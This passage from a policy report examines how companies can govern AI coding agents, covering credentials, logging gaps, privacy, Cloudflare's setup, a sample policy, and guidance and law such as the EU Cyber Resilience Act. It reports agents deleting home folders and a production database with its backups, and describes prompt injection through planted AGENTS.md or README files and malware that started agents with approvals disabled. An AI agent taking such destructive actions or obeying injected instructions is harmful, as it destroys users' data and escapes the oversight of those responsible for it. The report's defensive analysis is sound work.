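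A more reliable method is to give the agent its own credentials, with narrower rights than the developer's and a name that links them to that developer. The logs of GitHub or the cloud provider then show which actions were the agent's and which were the developer's, and the company can cancel the agent's access without locking out the developer. Someone has to issue and renew these credentials, and the agent must not be able to find the developer's own login on the same machine.

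### What the logs can show

OpenTelemetry is a common format in which programs report what they do to a server that the company chooses. GitHub's *OpenTelemetry for agent monitoring* describes three kinds of data: traces, which show the steps of a session in order; metrics, which are counts and measurements; and events, which record single actions. According to AWS's *Coding Agent Insights*, Codex, Claude Code and Copilot all support the format, so one rule on logging can apply to all three. The contents differ:

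| Question after an incident | Claude Code | Copilot in VS Code |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools ran, and did they succeed? | Yes | Yes |
| What was the command, or the file? | Only if the company turns on tool details | Only if it turns on content capture |
| Who was the user? | Yes, with a Claude account | Off unless turned on, and missing from some kinds of session |
| What did the user ask? | Only the length of the prompt, unless the company turns on the text | Only if it turns on content capture |
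| What did a program started by the command do? | At most, what it printed | At most, what it printed |

Suppose the company in the online-shop example wants to know how the exchange-rate key got into the terminal's startup file. With Claude Code's standard reporting, an administrator could use a prompt's identifier to find all its tool calls, put them in order, and see that the agent had read files, run commands and made edits, but not which ones. With tool details turned on, the records would also include the path of the `.env` file, the edit to the startup file and the full `curl` command. If the agent had typed the key into that command, the log would contain the key too.

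The log would also show `npm install`, but not the files that an install script opened.

Records of approval are also incomplete. Claude Code distinguishes a "yes" at a prompt from a decision by a hook or by the settings, but it records an allow rule, auto mode and bypassPermissions all as "settings". A separate event records each change of mode, but a session that started in bypassPermissions and stayed there wouldn't produce one. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*, says that Codex's records let a company prove that every shell command had either a matching rule or a person's approval. But a company that kept only the 10% sample he suggests for routine monitoring couldn't prove this.

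Some gaps in the records depend on configuration. A project's settings can't send Claude Code's records to another server, but they can turn off a type of record unless the administrator or the user's own environment has fixed that setting. Claude Code also deletes session transcripts from the machine after 30 days by default, so a later investigation may have only the company's server. *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case*, by the security vendor PromptArmor, found a similar weakness in Codex as of May 2026, when reporting was a managed default that users could change during a session. It suggested adding a hook to the requirements file to get around this.

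### When logs become surveillance

A prompt log can show an employer what a developer didn't understand, how long they were stuck, and anything private they typed. A manager could also use it to rank people. In Tech Adventures in Business Central's *"Dev X used 200k tokens with Opus" is not telemetry* (2026), a developer who rolled out Claude Code and Copilot to a team writes, "I'd rather someone read my browser history than my prompt history."

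His server keeps only the records he needs to answer his questions, such as which plugins people use and what each repository costs. It deletes the text of commands before storing anything and replaces each email address with a scrambled code. He also drops counts of lines of code and commits, because he doesn't want anyone to mistake the dashboard for a productivity score. He acknowledges that the codes aren't anonymous. Anyone with the secret value used to make them could run the staff list through the same calculation and match every name.

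This setup is good for managing a rollout, but it also discards the tool approvals and commands that an investigator would need after a deletion or a leak. A company can instead keep usage totals that managers can see and a separate log of commands that only the security team can open after an incident, and neither record needs to include prompts.

Some products make it easier than others to collect commands without prompts. Claude Code has separate switches for the two. In Copilot, a single switch turns on commands, prompts, responses and tool results together, so a company that wants only the commands would have to delete the rest when it reaches the company's server, and developers would have to trust that it does. Developers' right to be consulted and the limits on what an employer may keep depend on local law.

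### One sign-in for every agent at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, controls its agents partly through their connection to the models. *The AI engineering stack we built internally*, by Thakur, Roe-Meschke and Bhatia, describes the system as of April 2026. A developer runs one command and signs in with their usual company account. The agent then automatically receives its list of models, tools and permissions.

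Every request to a model goes through Cloudflare's relay, which checks the sign-in and adds the model provider's key, so the laptops hold no provider keys. The relay also replaces the developer's email address with a random identifier, so the company can track costs by user without sending names to the model providers. A second gateway puts 13 MCP servers, with more than 182 tools, behind one sign-in.

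In one 30-day period, 3,683 people used the tools, including 93% of the research and development staff. The relay covers different agents because it doesn't depend on their settings, and the team says it let them add features later without changing anything on anyone's laptop.

The system isn't a full policy for all coding agents, though. Local settings always take priority over the shared ones, so a developer can loosen the permissions. Thakur and colleagues also describe how the system tracks costs and usage, but a relay for model requests can't detect what an install script does on a laptop. A developer with a personal account at a model provider could avoid the relay unless the network blocked that provider. Nearly everything in the system is a Cloudflare product, so the post is also advertising.

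### A sample policy

The following text covers the parts discussed above. The time limits are placeholders.

1. This policy covers any program that lets a model's output start a process, change a file or call a service on a machine that holds company code or logins, unless a person carries out each step.
2. The platform team keeps a list of approved agents, with an owner, a minimum version and the required settings for each. It answers requests for new ones within two working days.
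3. Agents run commands in a sandbox that limits where they can write and which addresses they can reach. A person or an approved classifier must approve anything outside it.
4. Administrators fix these limits in settings that users and projects can't change, and test them every month.
5. Agents use their own short-lived credentials, which name the responsible developer and can't change production systems.
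6. Agents report each command, its time, its result and the source of its approval to a company log, without prompts or replies. Only the security team can read the log, and it deletes entries after 90 days.
7. Anything an agent starts follows the same rules, and the person who started the first agent is responsible for it.
8. Developers don't run agents on company code on personal machines. They can use an approved cloud session instead.
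9. A team lead can grant a written exception for one project, for up to 30 days.
10. Anyone who sees an agent do unexpected damage stops it, disconnects the machine from the network, saves the session log and calls the security team, which replaces exposed keys.

Line 3 relies on the sandbox because people approve so many dangerous commands when prompted. Line 10 puts disconnecting first because some malware, such as Hades, deletes files when someone cancels a stolen token. Not every product can meet every line today. For example, Copilot's identity records don't cover sessions in what Microsoft calls the Agent Host, so those sessions would need an exception or another way to identify the user.

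### Three hard cases

**A code-completion plug-in** is outside the policy because a person carries out each step. It still sends source code to a vendor, so the company needs a separate rule for that. However, the same extension often includes an agent. Copilot, for example, offers completion and agent mode in one editor, and the policy applies as soon as someone can switch agent mode on. A company that has approved only completion has to disable the agent or put Copilot on the list in line 2.

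Line 7 covers **an agent started by another agent**, but enforcement depends on how that agent starts. Claude Code and Copilot can both record a subagent's work under the session that launched it. If Claude Code starts Codex with a shell command, Codex follows its own managed settings. Claude Code doesn't pass its reporting settings to programs it starts, so the Codex session goes unrecorded unless the administrator has configured reporting in Codex too. If tracing, a beta feature, is on, Claude Code gives each command an identifier that another program could use to link the two records. Otherwise an investigator has to match them by machine and time.

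An agent started by another program may have nobody to ask for approval, so it needs the same refuse-by-default setting as an agent in continuous integration. Managed settings also help when the program that starts the agent is malicious. The Nx malware started agents with permission prompts switched off, and disabling bypassPermissions in managed settings would probably have blocked that option in Claude Code.

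**A personal laptop** falls under the policy if it holds company code or a saved company login, and line 8 then forbids local agents on it. The company can enforce this only if its repositories and cloud accounts block machines it doesn't manage. Some settings depend on the developer's account instead of the machine. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, Codex fetches the company's requirements when someone signs in with a Business or Enterprise account. Copilot can also take managed settings from the GitHub account in use. But a developer who signs in with a personal subscription gets none of these settings.

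Logging is also harder to justify on a personal laptop, because an agent signed in to the company account could report commands from the owner's private projects. Line 8 would stop all local use at a small company where everyone works on their own laptop. Such a company could instead require a virtual machine for company work and collect logs only from there.

### Do strict rules drive people to unapproved tools?

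The Codex user who lost 240 GB after enabling full access stayed within one product, but another developer might switch to a personal account on a different one. The company would then lose both its limits and its logs.

A rule's effect depends on how many people follow it as well as on how strict it is. Suppose an approved agent under loose rules causes one unit of harm per developer each year, strict rules cut that to half a unit, and a developer who switches to an unapproved agent causes three. Strict rules then do more harm than loose ones if they lead more than 20% of developers to switch. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the BlueFlag figure doesn't show why people used unapproved agents.

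Cloudflare's adoption figures suggest that people will use an official tool when it takes one command to set up, though the figures don't measure how many employees also used something else. In the sample policy, the two-day answer in line 2, the cloud session in line 8 and the exceptions in line 9 are meant to make the approved route easier. They work only if someone has time to answer the requests. If people keep needing exceptions to the same sandbox limit, the limit is probably wrong for that kind of work, and the team should change the settings in the appendix.

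## What do official guidance and law require?

As of December 2026, companies have plenty of official advice about AI agents but few binding rules. The advice comes mainly from American and British agencies, and a company can ignore it unless a contract requires compliance. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, but the part already in force requires companies to report security problems in their products and has little effect on the laptops where developers build them.

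| Text | Status | Whom it addresses | Does it reach the developer machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI agents from six agencies | Advice, May 2026 | Organisations that build, sell or use agents | Yes, without naming it |
| UK interim advice on agents | Advice, August 2026 | Organisations that build or run agents | Yes, wherever an agent runs |
| Secure Software Development Framework (US) | Recommendation, which a contract can make binding | Software producers and their customers | Yes, as part of how software is made |
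| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Binding since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers of products on the EU market | Only if an incident there affects a product |
| Cyber Resilience Act, full product rules | Binding from 11 December 2027 | The same manufacturers | Through what they require of the product |

### The joint guidance of May 2026

CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, released guidance on AI agents on 1 May with the National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The full text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), doesn't mention coding tools or laptops, but a coding agent fits its definition of agentic AI as a system that uses a language model to make decisions and take actions.

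The agencies recommend "never granting" an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Running an agent with all of a developer's rights goes against this advice. Taken literally, the limit on tasks would rule out much professional programming, since a company's source code is usually sensitive. A team could argue that a sandbox and narrow credentials make the work low-risk. The agencies leave that judgement to each organisation, which they expect to rate an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

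Several of their other recommendations differ from how coding agents normally run:

| Recommendation | Usual practice with coding agents |
|---|---|
| By default, agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person | Codex asks the user, while Claude Code's auto mode leaves most cases to a classifier |
| Each agent has its own identity | Claude Code normally acts under the developer's account |
| Credentials expire when the job is done | Agents use whatever logins they find on the laptop |
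| Agents can't change their own privileges | The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex protect settings files, but Claude Code's is off by default |
| A person approves outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records | It depends on the permission mode |

The guidance doesn't settle whether a person or a classifier should approve commands. The agencies want human approval for high-impact actions, although they acknowledge that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. They also recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before they run, which resembles auto mode. But they want designers or operators, not the AI system, to decide when a person must approve. In auto mode, Anthropic's rules determine which calls go to the classifier, and a model then judges each one, so a company could read auto mode as either following or violating the guidance.

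In their guidance on logging, the agencies recommend monitoring user prompts and the agent's internal reasoning as well as its tool calls. This is more monitoring than many developers would accept, and it would raise the same surveillance problem as any prompt log.

### The UK's interim advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published further advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC advises organisations always to run agents in a "robust sandbox" that controls their local and network access. It also says organisations should be able to stop an agent immediately, and outside services should be able to tell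 easily whose agent is contacting them.

Claude Code's default settings don't follow this advice, because they leave the sandbox off. Codex follows it only in part, because its sandbox doesn't cover MCP servers.

British officials have also addressed AI coding tools specifically, though mostly the code they write. In Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*, the head of the NCSC calls for these tools to be designed and trained "from the outset" not to introduce vulnerabilities. A tool could meet that standard and still delete a developer's home folder. The most specific public advice on what agents do to a laptop is unofficial and comes from OWASP, which names Claude Code, Cursor and Codex and warns that many developers let such tools run with automatic approval and the developers' full permissions.

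### NIST's framework and its work on agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency, released version 1.1 of its Secure Software Development Framework in February 2022. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed revision that was open for public comment until 30 January 2026. At the end of May, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* still listed version 1.1 as final.

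NIST's Secure Software Development Framework recommends high-level practices and isn't binding by itself, but customers can require suppliers to follow it. CISA's *NIST SP 800-218, Secure Software Development Framework V1.1* advises organisations to buy software that meets the practices and to use the framework's terms when giving suppliers their requirements. Because the framework covers how software is made, a customer could use it to ask how a supplier limits agents on its developers' laptops, which testing the finished product wouldn't reveal. A July 2024 supplement on developing AI models mainly concerns companies that make models, not programmers who use them.

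NIST has also begun an initiative on agents themselves. It supports US participation in international standards bodies, open-source protocol development, and research on agents' security and identity, according to CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026). Pillsbury, a law firm, described it in the spring as a process of public comments and listening sessions. The initiative could eventually produce a standard way to tell an agent's actions from its user's, but so far it imposes no duties on companies that use coding agents.

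In October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published practices for responding to incidents with highly capable agents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, argues that the document mainly serves organisations that train or evaluate such agents. The document may also apply to companies that deploy them, but its definition of an incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because those actions count as instructed. If a planted AGENTS.md file made an agent install malware, that would not count as an incident.

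### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products on the EU market. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the reporting duties in Article 14 took effect on 11 September 2026, more than a year before the full product rules apply. Manufacturers file reports on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, they must report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect a product's security. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, describes this as a move from mainly voluntary sharing to a legal requirement.

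A manufacturer must report a vulnerability or incident "of which it becomes aware", according to *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026). Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, adds that manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems, but their reporting duty does cover products sold before the act applied, including ones they no longer support.

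On its own, a duty to report known problems gives a company little reason to record what its agents do. Logging every install makes the company more likely to trace a problem to its product and then have to report the problem.

The act can also apply to the agent's vendor. A coding agent installed on a laptop is a software product, so a vendor that offers one in the EU appears to be a manufacturer with the same reporting duties.

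### A malicious package in a shipped product

Suppose a company sells accounting software in several EU countries. While adding a currency feature, an agent on a developer's laptop installs a package whose name is almost identical to a popular one's. When the agent runs the tests, the package's code copies the developer's login keys to a server abroad. The package also contains code that will send customers' invoices to the attacker. The pull request shows one new line in the package list, a reviewer approves it, and the company ships the next version. Two months later, a customer notices the traffic.

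The act's reporting duties would probably apply as follows:

| Event | The software company | The agent's vendor |
|---|---|---|
| The package steals keys from the laptop | Has to report only if it knows of the theft and the theft is a severe incident for the product's security | No duty |
| The company ships the package without knowing | No duty yet | No duty |
| The company learns that the package is stealing invoices | Must notify through ENISA's platform | No duty, if the agent worked as designed |
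| Attackers got the package installed through a flaw in the agent | Must still report on its own product | Must report the flaw once it learns that attackers are exploiting it |

The theft of the keys is the hardest event to classify. If the keys open only a test account, the product is unaffected. If they let the attacker publish new versions of the accounting software, the theft could count as a severe incident even before the attacker releases anything malicious. Addleshaw Goddard suggests considering a voluntary report when the classification is unclear.

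The vendor's position is less clear if the agent installed the package because of instructions hidden in a README. Authorities could consider that a vulnerability in the agent, since an outsider controlled what it did, or a known limit of language models that the documentation warns about. If they considered it a vulnerability, vendors might have to report a very large number of attacks.

The act's reporting duties don't cover some of the harm in this example. Developers at other companies may have installed the same package and removed it before shipping anything. Their stolen keys are just as useful to the attacker, but their companies have no product to report on. The duties also don't require anyone to explain why the agent could install an unknown package without a check. Data-protection law or a contract may add other duties, for example if the stolen data included customers' names.

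The advisory texts would have applied much earlier. The May guidance warns that agents can be exposed to untrusted code when they load new packages, and recommends verifying outside components before use and keeping a list of trusted ones. A sandbox like the one the NCSC describes could have blocked the connection to the server abroad. The company could have ignored all of this advice without breaking any of the reporting rules.

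### What vendors say about responsibility

In their documentation, vendors leave most everyday responsibility with the user and the customer's administrators. Anthropic and OpenAI warn about the riskier settings in their products but let customers choose them.

OpenAI and Amazon have responded differently when something went wrong. After Codex deleted users' home folders, the head of OpenAI's Codex team promised more safeguards, treating the deletions partly as a product fault. Amazon blamed the engineer's access rights for the Kiro outage. Amazon was both the vendor and the customer in that case, so it had no outside customer to answer to for the agent's decision.

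Who would pay for a loss depends on the contract and local law, not on these statements. Under the May guidance, organisations should define legal accountability for agents in their own policies and clearly assign responsibility for errors. An internal policy can name the employee responsible for an agent, but it can't shift liability to the vendor.

### Should the law set the defaults?

David Soto, the chief information security officer at the security company Trellix, wants regulators to revise existing rules to specify how each one applies when an agent does the work. In IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, he calls the government's current efforts "barely starting". He is talking about agents in general, not permission modes. The agencies behind the May guidance do address defaults, but they only recommend that agents be "fail-safe by default".

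The best argument for going further is that the people who choose a setting don't bear all the harm it can cause. If a worm like Shai-Hulud starts spreading from a developer's laptop, much of the damage falls on other companies and their users. A buyer comparing two agents has little reason to consider that damage, and a vendor that asks for more approvals may lose customers to one that asks for fewer.

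IT Brew also reports that in May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the entire production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. A legally required default would have helped only if that permission came with the product. If someone at PocketOS had granted it, the company would have needed a limit that its own staff couldn't remove.

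Chris Harris, who runs the public-sector business at the security company DTEX, sees a smaller role for government. He told IT Brew that it lacks the resources to help companies at the necessary scale but can share best practices, and that companies will have to accept some risk while they learn. Responding to the NCSC's advice, Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, which also sells security software, said the right question is how much autonomy a particular use "actually earns". That suggests each buyer should set the limits, because the same agent might need tight ones at a bank and few on a student's project. Neither man rejected a law on defaults outright.

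Vendors have acted as if the choice belongs to them and their customers, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default on most plans in August 2026.

A rule that requires a specific control might keep a weaker one in place. If a law passed in early 2026 had required a person to approve every command, it would have prevented Anthropic's change, even though auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than people did in the company's own experiment. A rule that named a particular permission mode would also go out of date quickly, because vendors often rename and redesign these modes.

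A rule about results would last longer. It could require, for example, that a newly installed agent can't write outside the project folder without a person's approval. Codex's default settings already work this way, but Claude Code's don't. Such a rule would protect people who keep the default settings, but many users loosen them. If the required limit got in the way of ordinary work, more people might turn it off altogether.

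The EU may test the second kind of rule through the Cyber Resilience Act, which was not written specifically for coding agents. NCSC Ireland lists secure design among the Act's core aims, and manufacturers will have to meet its full product rules from December 2027. Authorities would then have to decide whether an agent that starts with its sandbox off is secure by design.
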